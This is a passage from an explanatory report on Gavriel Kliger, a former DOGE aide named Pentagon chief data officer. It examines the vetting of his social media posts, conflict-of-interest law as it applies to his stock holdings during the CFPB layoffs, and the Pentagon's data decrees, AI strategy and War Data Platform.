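The Pentagon's best-known rules on extremism, in Instruction 1325.06, did not apply to Kliger because they cover members of the armed forces, not civilian employees. The December 2021 version forbids "active participation" in extremist activities. Sharing or liking social media content can be a violation if the service member intends to promote or endorse extremist activity, which includes advocating widespread unlawful discrimination based on race. Even a soldier who had reposted Fuentes's joke could therefore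 have argued that he did not intend to endorse extremist activity.

Civilians are subject to a narrower law, section 7311 of title 5 of the US Code, which bars people from federal employment if they advocate overthrowing the constitutional form of government. Nothing reported about Kliger comes close to such advocacy.

The administration may have changed some of these rules by the time he became chief data officer, though it could not change the Supreme Court's decisions. OPM proposed further amendments to the suitability list in 2025, and Hegseth has long criticised the Pentagon's campaign against extremism in the ranks, so the 2021 instruction may have changed.

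### Two examples

Suppose an applicant for a Pentagon data job reposted a white supremacist's joke without comment two years ago, when she was 23. An official would have no ground on the suitability list for rejecting her. An investigator for a clearance might ask why she shared it, whether she knew who wrote it and whether she had shared anything similar. If she answers candidly and nothing else turns up, the matter probably ends there.

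If another applicant had reposted the same author 40 times in a year and added remarks such as "he's right about them", lack of context would not be a plausible excuse. The investigator would want to know whether he belongs to a group, whether he approves of violence or illegal discrimination, and whether he could treat colleagues of other races fairly. He might still obtain a clearance, because the allegiance guideline covers force and illegal means, not prejudice as such. But the pattern could count against him as poor judgement, and an agency could argue more convincingly that his presence would disrupt its work.

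Based on the documented facts, Kliger is closer to the first applicant. He has one Fuentes repost on record, with no known approving comment. His case is worse than hers because he was about to take a senior post and some of his own remarks show a taste for the same kind of humour.

### What is known of his clearance

No public record shows the level of Kliger's clearance, when he received it or whether anyone asked him about the posts. The White House's assurance about clearances, which it also gave Reuters two days before the first report on the posts, covered DOGE's engineers only as a group.

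The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts most of the government's background investigations, according to ABC News. It probably investigated Kliger, although no source confirms this. ABC also reported that the White House halted the FBI's background checks on some senior staff in February 2025, while checks for posts that need Senate confirmation continued. On his first day back in office, Trump had ordered interim clearances for White House staff whose investigations were incomplete. Neither step is known to have affected Kliger, who worked at OPM, but both make it harder to assume that everyone who joined the government in those weeks went through the usual process.

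His later access suggests that he passed some form of vetting. A chief data officer who enforces the data decrees could hardly do the job without handling classified material. Outsiders will seldom learn more, because privacy law protects employees' files. The most useful evidence would be confirmation from the Pentagon that investigators had seen the posts before March 6, or a finding by its inspector general.

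The administration had stronger evidence against Marko Elez, who later co-founded Cathedral with Kliger. Elez left DOGE in February 2025 over racist posts, according to Michigan Public's *Member of Elon Musk's DOGE team resigns after racist posts resurface* (2025). By March 5 he was at the Department of Health and Human Services, where he had access to sensitive systems, according to court filings cited by Fortune (2025). The posts kept Elez out of government for only about a month, so two reposts were unlikely to stop Kliger's promotion a year later.

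### Do the posts disqualify him?

Critics have rarely explained why the posts should matter for a data job. Their argument depends on three premises: that a repost signals approval, that approving of such views bears on a person's judgement or trustworthiness, and that the job requires that kind of trust.

The reposts are fair evidence that Kliger liked the posts, but weak evidence that he supports white supremacists, which is the charge he denied. People share posts for many reasons, including to mock them, but someone who shares a joke without comment usually finds it funny, and Kliger has not offered another explanation. Still, a person can laugh at one cruel post, or agree with Tate about visas, and reject most of what the joke's author or Tate stands for.

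The link between such views and trustworthiness is harder to defend. Someone with ugly opinions may handle secrets with complete care, and a government that excluded people for their opinions would make it easier for its successors to do the same. JD Vance gave a simpler version of this defence when he argued for Elez's return, writing, "I don't think stupid social media activity should ruin a kid's life," according to The Daily Beast's *Musk DOGE Staffer Caught Reposting White Supremacist Nick Fuentes*. But Kliger was 25 and working in government when the posts came to light, and the question was whether to give him a particular job, not whether to ruin his life. His posts do reflect poorly on his judgement, because a careful person in public life does not circulate Fuentes. They would be stronger evidence about his trustworthiness if he had ever used government data to harm a racial group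 or migrants, but there is no evidence that he did.

The Pentagon holds personal records on more than two million service members of every race and religion, many of them immigrants or the children of immigrants. People whose records the chief data officer can order released under the data decrees have good reason to want someone they believe will treat them fairly, and the officer also depends on their cooperation. This holds even if, as a defender could argue, the job involves architecture and access rules, and officials such as Stanley and Mapes could overrule or correct him. Kliger's remarks about deportation bear on this concern more directly than the reposts do, since they were his own words about people whom government records can identify.

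On the public evidence, the posts did not disqualify Kliger under any rule that applied to him. But they were a good reason for Hegseth or Michael to ask him, before the announcement, why he had shared Fuentes's post and whether he stood by what he had written about migrants. If either did, the Pentagon could have said so when Reuters asked for comment.

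## Checking for financial conflicts: the consumer bureau case and the Pentagon

Financial conflicts are easier to vet than opinions, because federal law defines them and senior officials have to disclose what they own. Kliger's disclosure became controversial in spring 2025, when he took part in mass layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates several companies whose shares he had listed. Ethics experts said he might have broken a criminal law, and the White House called the story a lie. Other holdings he had listed mattered more at the Pentagon, especially a stake of at least $1 million in Databricks, his former employer.

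### The conflict-of-interest law

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code forbids federal employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. It is meant to stop personal interests from affecting official actions and to guard against apparent conflicts as well as actual ones, according to the regulations on eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. A violation has five elements under the statute, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 18*:

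- The person is an officer or employee of the executive branch, even a temporary one.
- He takes part "personally and substantially" in his official role. Deciding, approving, recommending, advising and investigating all count.
- His work concerns a "particular matter", such as a contract, a claim, an application or a court case.
- He has a financial interest in that matter, or someone whose interests the law treats as his own does.
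- He knows about the interest.

The interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners count as his own, as do those of any organisation he serves as an officer, director or employee. So do the interests of anyone he is negotiating with for a job or has arranged to work for in the future. An engineer who plans to return to his old company therefore has a conflict over its contracts even if he owns none of its shares.

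The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which advises the executive branch on these rules, has interpreted "particular matter" as a term that can cover a decision about a small, identifiable group, such as the companies in one industry, but not a broad policy that affects many different interests. Under its interpretation, the official has a financial interest in the matter if it would have a "direct and predictable effect" on his finances. The decision must be closely linked to the gain or loss, but the amount does not matter.

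An official can break the law without taking a bribe, acting from a corrupt motive or profiting from the contract he works on. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025).

### Disclosure, recusal, sale and waivers

Checks for financial conflicts begin with disclosure reports. Most high-ranking officials file a public report of their assets every year and report certain transactions in between, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. Some lower-ranking employees file confidentially. Ethics officials at the agency review the reports and compare each filer's holdings with the work they will do.

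If they find a conflict, the official can stay out of the matter (recusal) or sell the asset. Recusal costs the official nothing but leaves part of the job to others, so it suits people whose conflict is narrow. When an agency orders a sale, the employee normally has no more than 90 days to complete it, according to the eCFR, and must stay out of matters affecting the asset until it is sold.

A waiver allows him to keep the asset and do the work. He has to describe the matter and fully disclose his interest to the official responsible for his appointment. Before he does the work, that official must decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect his service. The agency has to give a copy to anyone who asks, although it may remove some information.

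Small holdings need no waiver. OGE's regulations, reproduced in Chan Robles' *5 C.F.R. Subpart B*, exempt the following:

| Asset | Matter | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified mutual funds | Any matter affecting a company in the fund | None |
| Funds concentrated in one sector | Any matter affecting a company in that sector | $50,000 in all such funds |
| Publicly traded shares | A contract or case to which the company is a party | $15,000 in all affected companies |
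| Publicly traded shares | A contract or case that affects the company without its being a party | $25,000 in all affected companies |
| Publicly traded shares | A rule or policy for a whole group | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all |

Shares owned by a spouse or minor children count toward the limits. The limits apply to the shares' current value, so an official who supervises a contractor and whose shares in it rise from under $15,000 to $17,500 has to step aside, sell the excess or obtain a waiver. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) raised this limit from $5,000 to $15,000 in its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). OGE's *Public Participation Opportunities*, a list of its rule changes with entries up to July 2026, shows no later change to the share limits.

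An agency can also forbid its staff to own certain shares at all, and the exemptions do not protect anyone who breaks such a ban. In an example from Chan Robles, a bank regulator's employee who buys $2,000 of forbidden bank stock cannot rely on the $15,000 limit.

The CFPB bars its employees from owning securities in companies it supervises. Under the text published by FindLaw, new employees have 30 days to report such holdings and 90 days to sell them. They must also recuse themselves immediately from particular matters affecting those companies, unless the bureau's chief ethics official grants a waiver.

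### What Kliger disclosed

Kliger filed his public report on February 10, 2025, soon after he joined OPM. ProPublica's copy gives the value of most assets as a range, as these forms usually do. For example, it lists Kliger's Tesla stock as worth between $100,000 and $250,000.

At the end of April, ProPublica reported that Kliger owned "as much as $365,000" in four assets that CFPB employees may not hold. Apple and Tesla were on the bureau's list of prohibited companies, and its guidance separately barred the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Solana. On May 7, ProPublica reported that three more holdings on the form were also on the list, which brought the maximum total to $715,000.

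| Asset | Value on the form | When ProPublica counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $100,000–$250,000 | April |
| Apple | $15,000–$50,000 | April |
| Bitcoin | $15,000–$50,000 | April |
| Solana | $1,000–$15,000 | April |
| April total | $131,000–$365,000 | |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $100,000–$250,000 | May |
| Berkshire Hathaway | $15,000–$50,000 | May |
| Alibaba | $15,000–$50,000 | May |
| Total of all seven | $261,000–$715,000 | |

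The total nearly doubled because reporters had compared more of the form with the bureau's list. Kliger had not disclosed any new purchases. Both published figures are sums of the top of every range, so ProPublica wrote "as much as". Adding up the bottom of every range gives about $131,000 for the first four assets and $261,000 for all seven. The seven assets were worth between $261,000 and $715,000 in February 2025, and share prices had moved by the time of the layoffs in April.

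Even the lower figure is far above every exemption for shares, so the difference hardly matters legally. It does matter for fairness to Kliger, because readers who see "$715,000" in a headline may take it for an estimate when it is the highest value consistent with the form.

He also owned broad index funds, which the law exempts at any size.

### The warning and the layoffs

Congress created the CFPB after the 2008 financial crisis to supervise mortgages, credit cards, payment apps and other consumer finance. The second Trump administration wanted to make it much smaller. The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, also ran OMB. Kliger arrived on detail in early March 2025. At the end of that month, a federal judge blocked the administration's plan to wind down the bureau's operations and cut its staff.

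According to ProPublica, the bureau's ethics lawyers twice told Kliger to identify any prohibited investments. On April 10 they warned him that he owned prohibited shares and should not take part in any bureau activity that could benefit the companies. The account of the warning comes from an unnamed person familiar with it. Neither Kliger nor the White House is known to have disputed that he received it.

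The next day an appeals court partly lifted the judge's order. It allowed the bureau to dismiss employees it did not need for its legal duties, if it first made a "particularized assessment". On April 13, Vought emailed a small group of officials, including Kliger, under the subject line "CFPB RIF Work". (RIF stands for "reduction in force", the government's term for layoffs.) The text of the email is redacted in the court record. Hours later, the bureau's chief information officer wrote to Kliger and another DOGE aide, telling Kliger that he now had access to the bureau's computer systems, which "should allow you to do what you need to do".

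More than 1,400 employees, about 90 per cent of the staff, received layoff notices on April 17, including the ethics lawyers. An agency lawyer later told the court that, to the lawyer's knowledge, nobody left at the bureau had the expertise to meet its federal ethics obligations. The notices left Kliger with nobody at the bureau to ask about his shares, but they covered so much of the staff that the ethics lawyers' inclusion does not show that anyone singled them out for warning him.

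The most damaging account of Kliger's conduct comes from a federal employee on the layoff team who used the pseudonym "Alex Doe" out of fear of retaliation. Doe said in a sworn declaration that Kliger "managed" the layoffs, kept staff working for 36 hours straight to send the notices, and yelled at colleagues he thought were too slow, telling them they were incompetent. Lawyers for the bureau's unionised employees filed the declaration in their lawsuit against Vought, so it supports one side of a dispute, and Doe had learned of Kliger's role from colleagues. The emails are better evidence because officials carrying out the layoffs wrote them in the days before the layoffs began.

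The government gave the court a different account of who made the decisions, saying that the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, and two other lawyers had carried out the required assessment. Paoletta wrote that he planned to keep 50 of 248 employees in the enforcement division and 50 of 487 in supervision, to create a "streamlined and right-sized Bureau". On April 28 the appeals court restored the block on mass layoffs, and the bureau withdrew the notices.

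Kliger left on May 7, the day of ProPublica's second report and one day before the White House's deadline for him to sell his shares. Either could have influenced the timing, but no document shows that it did. His offboarding email gave the reason as "detail ended", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Employee Who Screamed for CFPB Job Cuts Leaves Agency* (2025).

### Did he break the law?

Two elements are easy to establish. Kliger was a federal employee, and he knew what he owned, since he had listed it two months earlier. Richard Briffault, who teaches government ethics at Columbia Law School, told ProPublica that the warning put Kliger "on notice" and made it hard to call his participation accidental.

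Kliger's participation in the layoffs was probably personal and substantial. The White House said that he "did not even manage" them, but an official can also violate section 208 by giving advice or making a recommendation. A better defence would be that Paoletta's team chose whom to lay off and Kliger only got the notices out, since purely clerical work would not be substantial. But Vought included him in a small planning group, and if Doe's account is accurate, he was directing other people's work.

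It is harder to determine whether the layoffs were a particular matter in which he had a financial interest. They were a specific decision about identifiable people, the bureau's employees. Apple and Tesla were not parties, and the layoffs would have affected them through weaker regulation. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, considered this sufficient, saying that destroying the bureau was likely to have "a direct and predictable effect" on his stock. Don Fox, a former general counsel of OGE, said the case looked like "a pretty clear-cut violation".

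They reason that companies spend less on compliance and face fewer penalties when a regulator loses most of its investigators. Six months earlier, Apple had agreed to pay the bureau a $25 million penalty over its credit card, though it strongly disagreed with the bureau's description of its conduct. Tesla offers car loans, which the bureau also oversees.

A defence lawyer could answer that a layoff notice would raise a company's share price only if the remaining staff dropped a case or failed to open one, the company saved money as a result, and investors noticed. A $25 million penalty is also tiny for Apple. The size of the gain is legally irrelevant, but a small gain makes a predictable effect on the share price harder to prove. There is even less evidence connecting Alibaba and Berkshire Hathaway with the bureau's work. The argument about Bitcoin and Solana is weak too, although a 2022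 OGE memorandum forbids employees who own any amount of cryptocurrency from working on particular matters that could directly affect its value.

No exemption would have covered the shares, because his Tesla stock alone was worth at least $100,000 when he filed the form, four times the highest limit for a single company. A waiver issued beforehand would have allowed him to work on the layoffs while holding the shares. The White House did not say whether he had asked for one.

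The courts' later reversal would not have helped him either, because the offence is taking part in the matter. On the public evidence, Kliger may well have violated section 208, but a conviction would have been far from certain. Fox's term "clear-cut" fits the ethics warning better, because the warning was broader than the criminal law. The lawyers told Kliger to stay out of anything that could benefit the companies, and within days he was helping to dismiss most of the people who supervised them.

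### The White House's deadline

A White House spokesperson told ProPublica that Kliger had 90 days from his start date to sell his shares, "which is May 8th", but did not identify the rule. The CFPB gives new employees 90 days, but May 8 is 90 days after February 7, about a month before Kliger is reported to have started there. The White House probably counted from the start of his government service. Counting from his arrival at the bureau would have given him until early June.

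By either count, he left before the deadline, so the reply is a reasonable defence to the charge that he owned forbidden shares for too long. It is not a defence to the charge that he should have stayed out of the layoffs while he owned them, because the duty to recuse begins immediately. No one has said publicly whether he was selling the shares in those weeks.

### The complaints

On May 20, the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law and government ethics, asked the bureau's inspector general and OGE to examine the case. Its complaint accused Kliger of violating the CFPB's ban on shares, not the criminal law (Campaign Legal Center, 2025). It also addressed a possible loophole, which was that Kliger's permanent employer was another agency. Staff on a detail of more than 30 days have to follow the host agency's ethics rules, and he had been at the bureau for about six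 weeks when the notices went out.

The complaint is weaker on the alleged violation. It says he "appears to have failed" to sell the shares but does not address the 90 days the rule allows. It also suggests the ban covers Bitcoin and Solana because the bureau had proposed extending consumer protections to virtual currency accounts. That seems doubtful, since the ban applies to securities in supervised companies and the proposal was not yet final.

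Eight days later, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Jack Reed asked the Justice Department, OGE and three inspectors general to investigate. They also named DOGE staff at the Treasury who owned shares in banks, technology companies and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. The senators called the conflicts "obvious" in Kliger's case, but Warren's office acknowledged uncertainty about the questions on which a prosecution of him would depend: whether the aides had sold shares or received waivers, and whether they had worked on "particular matters" with a "direct and predictable effect" on their finances.

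The Justice Department declined to comment, OGE said it does not discuss situations in specific agencies, and the CFPB and Kliger did not reply, according to ProPublica. The White House had already dismissed the allegations as "another attempt to diminish DOGE's critical mission". It is unclear whether any of the offices later opened an investigation. The complaints and the experts' opinions are allegations, not findings by an inspector general or a court.

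Briffault doubted that Kliger would face consequences, because the Trump Justice Department had "greatly deprioritized" public corruption. Prosecutions under section 208 are uncommon anyway. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement records, counts two in the 2026 fiscal year and does not name the defendants. Federal crimes usually have a five-year time limit, so prosecutors could bring charges over the April 2025 layoffs until April 2030.

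The people who vetted Kliger for the Pentagon should have been able to get the missing facts easily. They could have asked him for sale records and any waiver, and asked the bureau's inspector general whether a case was open. Even a good answer from Kliger would not have excused taking part in the layoffs, but his answer would have shown whether he took the ethics rules seriously after the bureau's ethics lawyers and the press raised them.

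### Databricks and the Pentagon

At the Pentagon, Kliger was no longer subject to the CFPB's list of prohibited shares, but section 208 still applied to him. His largest disclosed asset, which had attracted little attention at the bureau, was vested Databricks stock units worth between $1 million and $5 million. They were worth more than all his prohibited holdings at the bureau combined. He also had options to buy 639 shares for $46,956. He valued those shares at $59,107, about $12,000 more, and promised not to exercise the options while in government.

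As chief data officer, Kliger oversaw the design of a department-wide "federated data architecture". Decisions about which software to buy for it, or which technical standards suppliers had to meet, could have affected a data company such as Databricks whether or not it already had a Pentagon contract. A purchase would clearly have been a particular matter. The exemptions for small shareholdings would not have applied, because they cover publicly traded shares and Databricks was privately held when he filed.

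Kliger's unpaid leave from Databricks raised a separate issue. In his February 2025 report, he wrote that his stock vesting was paused and that he received no benefits. Those terms helped him comply with section 209 of title 18, which forbids outside employers to supplement a federal employee's salary. But a right to return to Databricks would probably be an arrangement about future employment under section 208. If he was still on leave in March 2026, the company's financial interests counted as his own, and selling all his shares would not have removed the conflict unless he also resigned from Databricks or stayed out of its business with the Pentagon.

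The form lists no interest in OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic, but it lists Alphabet. Alphabet's subsidiary Google supplied the first model on GenAI.mil and holds one of the Pentagon's AI contracts worth up to $200 million, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI's Up-To-$200M Pentagon Deals Help Shape Military AI* (2026). Kliger also disclosed holdings of $100,000 to $250,000 in Microsoft, a large supplier of cloud services to the Pentagon, and $50,000 to $100,000 in the chip designer Arm.

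If Kliger still owned the Alphabet shares in 2026, he could not lawfully have helped decide on a Google contract without a waiver. At the values he reported in 2025, the shares were worth at least six times the limit for a company that is a party to the contract. A decision about one of Google's competitors could also have been a problem, because the limit is only $25,000 when a contract affects a company that is not a party to it. His shares would have been over the limit for work on Pentagon-wide rules for AI suppliers as well. General work on AI strategy would have been safer, since a broad policy may not count as a particular matter.

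Recusal would have been awkward because the announcement of his appointment said he would work directly with the frontier AI labs, which would be hard to do while staying out of every discussion of Google. Selling the Alphabet shares would have been simple. The Databricks stock was harder to sell because it had no public market, although according to the form he had sold some units in an earlier tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares. A workable arrangement might have been to sell the public shares and let Stanley or Mapes handle any decision involving Databricks, provided that the Pentagon put the recusal in writing and notified the staff who prepared such decisions.

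No disclosure report, sale or recusal by Kliger from his months at the Pentagon has become public, and there is no evidence that he worked on a contract with Databricks or Google while he had a stake in the company. The 2025 form is poor evidence of what he owned a year later. He may have sold everything, or the Pentagon may have given him a waiver.

If Kliger's post required public disclosure, he had to file an annual report by mid-May 2026, unless he had already left or received an extension, and a final report within 30 days of leaving government. Anyone can ask the Pentagon for these reports and for any waiver. A report listing no Databricks or Alphabet shares would largely resolve the concern about his investments. If a report still listed them, the next question would be whether he had a written recusal.

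This check may become weaker for his successors. In July 2026, OGE exempted certain career employees in Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for posts that influence policy, from ethics reporting requirements. The Pentagon could conceivably put the chief data officer in this category, because the officer must be a nonpolitical employee and shapes policy on data. Officers would still be banned from working on matters that affect their own finances, but journalists might have no form to compare with their decisions, as they had for Kliger.

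### Emil Michael's investments

Kliger's superior, Emil Michael, faced a similar question the month Kliger was appointed. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026) reported that Michael had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor of Anthropic while he was a central figure in the decision to blacklist Anthropic. The article, which republished an investigation by the news outlet The Lever, argued that he might have an incentive to steer contracts towards certain AI companies. The Lever had reviewed his financial disclosures.

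The decision and the investment are more closely connected here than they were at the CFPB. When the Pentagon restricts one named AI supplier, that supplier's rivals can expect to win some of the lost business. A stake worth millions is too large for any exemption for small shareholdings. Michael could still have acted lawfully if he had sold the stake beforehand or held a waiver that covered the decision. The investment also does not prove that he acted for money, because the Pentagon had its own dispute with Anthropic over the military use of the company's models.

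## Getting the military's data released for AI

According to his official biography, Kliger's first duty was to "unlock" the Pentagon's data for AI. Hegseth had complained in January 2026 that too much of it was "stranded" in separate databases where operators and engineers could not see it, as Air University reported. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel that advises the defense secretary, had already called access to data the "central enterprise-level obstacle" to troops using it.

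### Why military data is hard to share

The services and defence agencies bought their computer systems separately, usually for one job each, so a squadron's repair log, a depot's stock list and a hospital's patient records have different owners. Some reluctance to share is reasonable, because the owner may be blamed if a shared dataset leaks, while any benefit goes to the team that asked for it.

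The systems also describe the same things differently. One may identify a part by the manufacturer's number and another by a military stock number, so someone has to match the entries before a model can learn from both.

Classified data sits on separate networks for each level of secrecy, and users need both a clearance and a reason to see it. Officials often set the level too high. In August 2026 the Pentagon told potential suppliers that hundreds of officials could classify information and that the outdated tools these officials used caused many errors, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

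The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies use records about individuals. An agency's employees may see these records if their duties require it, but the agency must publish a notice describing each system of records and its uses. Contracts also restrict the military's use of data, because manufacturers often keep the rights to technical data about their weapons. GAO (2025) found that weapon programme staff do not always plan properly for the data rights they need.

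### Federated data and the data decrees

Kliger was responsible for designing a federated data architecture, which leaves data with its owners under common rules instead of copying everything into one central store. The people who know the data best can then correct it, and a break-in at one system does not expose all the others. But the architecture fails if owners neglect their responsibilities.

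Users find datasets through a data catalogue, which lists who owns each one, what it contains and how to connect to it. The catalogue does not hold the data itself.

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued the data decrees on May 5, 2021, in the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). A Pentagon news story, the Department of Defense's *DOD Aims to Transform Itself Into a Data-Centric Organization*, described them as the department's first. The five decrees told its components to:

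1. Share data as widely as possible, as a resource of the whole department, and maximise the rights to use it.
2. Publish their datasets in the federated catalogue, with common specifications for connecting to them.
3. Provide automated interfaces that outside systems can read, using standard technology that no single company controls.
4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
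5. Follow the industry's best practice in controlling access, encrypting data and monitoring its use.

Under the first decree, a service could no longer treat its data as its own property. But Hicks set no penalty for ignoring the decrees. Less than three years later, the Defense Innovation Board reported that the decrees had been hard to carry out across the department and blamed "unfocused implementation".

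### What the AI strategy orders

Hegseth revived the decrees in his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, published by the Department of War (2026). It contains these provisions on data:

- **Enforcement:** The Chief Digital and AI Office must enforce the decrees, and every component must comply.
- **Catalogues:** Components had 30 days, until February 8, to deliver their current catalogues to the AI office. The catalogues must cover all classification levels.
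- **Intelligence:** The under secretary for intelligence and security had the same 30 days to set up ways of using intelligence data.
- **Release:** The AI office may order the release of any Pentagon data to "cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines".
- **Refusal:** Anyone who denies the AI office's request for data must justify this to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, within seven days.
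- **Appeal:** Michael must then "remediate or escalate to the Deputy Secretary", Steve Feinberg.

The strategy does not list acceptable grounds for refusing to release data, but its conditions for release imply three: the user lacks a clearance, has no valid purpose, or would breach security rules. A federal law such as the Privacy Act would be a fourth ground, although the strategy does not mention privacy. The strategy also does not specify who in a component may refuse, or whether an order to release data takes effect while the data's owner objects.

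Michael oversees the AI office, so he is not a neutral judge of these disputes. Read literally, the strategy does not let him uphold a refusal, though in practice he could presumably accept a well-justified one. The rule deliberately favours release because, under the old decrees, an owner who did nothing usually kept the data.

The barrier removal team in Michael's office could waive an internal Pentagon rule on data sharing but not the Privacy Act, which is a statute.

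### The chief data officer's own powers

The AI strategy does not mention the chief data officer. His powers come from the 2021 memorandum and from *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability*, a second order the Department of War issued on January 9, 2026. Advana was the Pentagon's main platform for data analysis, and the order turned its core into the War Data Platform.

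| Power or duty | Who holds it | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Order the release of data | AI office, led by Cameron Stanley | Department of War, AI strategy |
| Enforce the data decrees and collect the catalogues | AI office | Department of War, AI strategy |
| See all Pentagon data | Chief data officer | Department of Defense, 2021 |
| Issue data policy and help settle disputes over access | Chief data officer | Department of Defense, 2021 |
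| Bring financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data into good order, with the deputy chief financial officer | AI office and chief data officer | Department of War, Advana order |

Kliger's biography says that he enforced the decrees, a job the strategy gives to Stanley's office. He therefore probably did it on Stanley's behalf, although no written delegation is public. His own post carried weaker powers. He could look at any dataset and mediate disputes, but the 2021 memorandum did not let him order a service to share its data. It is also unclear how many of those powers the post kept after the AI office absorbed the chief data officer's staff.

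### A request for helicopter records

Suppose an Army logistics team wants a model that predicts when helicopter gearboxes will fail. The Army's Black Hawk and the Navy's Seahawk are versions of the same design, so the Navy's repair records would give the model more failures to learn from. The team finds the records in the Navy's catalogue and asks the AI office to obtain them.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
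|---|---|---|
| Check the team's clearance and purpose, then request the data or order its release | AI office | No limit |
| Release the records or refuse | Navy | No limit |
| Justify a refusal | Navy | Seven days |
| Remedy the refusal or pass it up | Michael | No limit |
| Make the final decision | Feinberg | No limit |

The Navy refuses on June 10 because the logs name individual mechanics and show how many helicopters at each base can fly. It has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. The deadline is June 17 if those days run from the refusal, but the strategy is unclear on this. Michael could tell the Navy to remove the names and bases, which a gearbox model does not need, and release the rest. If the Navy still objected, he could send the dispute to Feinberg.

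To keep the data back, the Navy would do better to say it was still reviewing the request than to refuse it. Without a denial, it would have nothing to justify and the seven days would never begin. The AI office could then order the release, but only if someone there was following the request closely. The Army team would have even less protection if it asked the Navy directly, because the seven-day rule covers only requests from the AI office.

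The manufacturer might also own the rights to some of the technical data in the records. Neither Michael nor Feinberg could settle that by overruling the Navy.

### What can go wrong

Data that is easy to obtain can still be wrong. In November 2026, GAO warned that the Pentagon would struggle to solve its munitions shortages without better oversight of its inventory, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO calls for broad munitions plan, better data management from Pentagon* (2026). An AI model trained on inaccurate stock records would give inaccurate forecasts. Staff would find the errors when they counted the actual stock or when two systems gave different totals for the same item.

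Datasets that are harmless separately can reveal secrets when someone combines them. Repair logs, parts orders and flight schedules may each be unclassified, but together they could show which squadrons are unfit to fight. In 2018, researchers noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases. One sign of this problem at the Pentagon would be security officials raising the classification of a combined dataset, though outsiders might never learn of it.

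Wider access also makes it easier to use personal records for new purposes, a danger that Kliger's plans for the tax agency's databases had raised too. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the War Data Platform team had set up two-way sharing of important logistics and personnel datasets, including TRAC2ES, a system for managing the evacuation of patients. Its data could help planners find a patient a seat on a medical flight, but it could also help a commander predict which soldiers are likely to become a burden, a use the patients did not expect when they were evacuated. There is no evidence that the Pentagon has used the data that way. Outsiders can compare a new use with the notices that the Privacy Act requires, and a use that no notice covers would be a warning sign.

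Data owners who delay are harder to catch than those who refuse, because they can send an old copy, leave out important fields or let a connection break. The best measure would be the time between a request and a working data feed, together with the number of disputes that reach Michael.

Hegseth told officials to treat risk trade-offs and "equities", the interests of the organisations concerned, "as if we were at war". That approach is sensible when a service is merely protective of its gearbox records, but it is a poor guide for patient records, because patients bear the risk and have no say in the decision.

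### The War Data Platform

The War Data Platform is the best test of whether the Pentagon can carry out these orders. Its predecessor, Advana, began as a tool for the comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, and gained so many users and applications that Federal News Network called it a "victim of its own success". Then it lost much of its staff. In Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), current and former officials said the cuts were "crippling progress", and one described an 80 per cent cut in contract staff. The article linked the setback to DOGE. Kliger was working for DOGE at other agencies then and is not known to have been involved.

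The January order split Advana into three programmes. One expands the shared data layer, one supports the Pentagon's financial audit, and one moves or closes the remaining applications. The AI office had 60 days, until March 10, to produce a plan for the new platform. The Pentagon announced Kliger's appointment four days before that deadline, so most of the planning must have happened before he took over. The office must also report to Feinberg every 45 days until the platform and the audit programme are fully working, but these reports are not public.

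*Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by November the platform was receiving regular data from 70 critical systems that hold most of the Pentagon's financial data. The comptroller, Jules Hurst, told Vincent that repairing all the old systems within two years was "not feasible", so the Pentagon was copying their data into the platform and checking it there. This may be the only practical way to meet the 2028 deadline for a clean audit, in which auditors accept the accounts without reservations. Cross-checking will catch many mistakes, but not a transaction that nobody recorded. Copying the data also makes the architecture less federated than the name suggests, since much of the data is now stored in two places.

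Accenture Federal Services is connecting the platform's parts under a five-year order worth more than $821 million. People familiar with the deal were uneasy about how the government handled it, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026).

A Pentagon finance official, Shawn Lennon, told Vincent that Databricks software is "at the core" of the platform. This bears on Kliger's Databricks stake because the January order required the chief data officer to help improve the data going into the platform. If the Pentagon pays Databricks according to use, that work could have increased the company's income. But Lennon spoke months after Kliger had left. Kliger is not known to have taken part in choosing or paying for the software, and he may have sold his stake or recused himself.

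### Two audits of the platform

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the AI office had not put in place several required controls on the links between Advana and the 437 systems that supplied its data, which created security risks, MeriTalk reported. The finding gives owners good reason to hesitate before connecting another system.

The DoW Inspector General (2026) made 12 recommendations. Management had disagreed with or not fully addressed ten of them, and the inspector general asked for further comments by June 8. The audit's project number dates from 2024, so the failings probably began well before Kliger's appointment. The comments were due near the end of his time in the post, and it is unclear whether he worked on them.

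In September, however, the Department of War announced that independent examiners had found the platform's controls over financial reporting well designed and effective. The two findings don't conflict, because the examiners looked at financial reporting inside the platform, while the inspector general looked at its connections with other systems. The inspector general's criticism matters more than the examiners' finding for AI projects that draw on personnel or logistics data.

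### How the services responded

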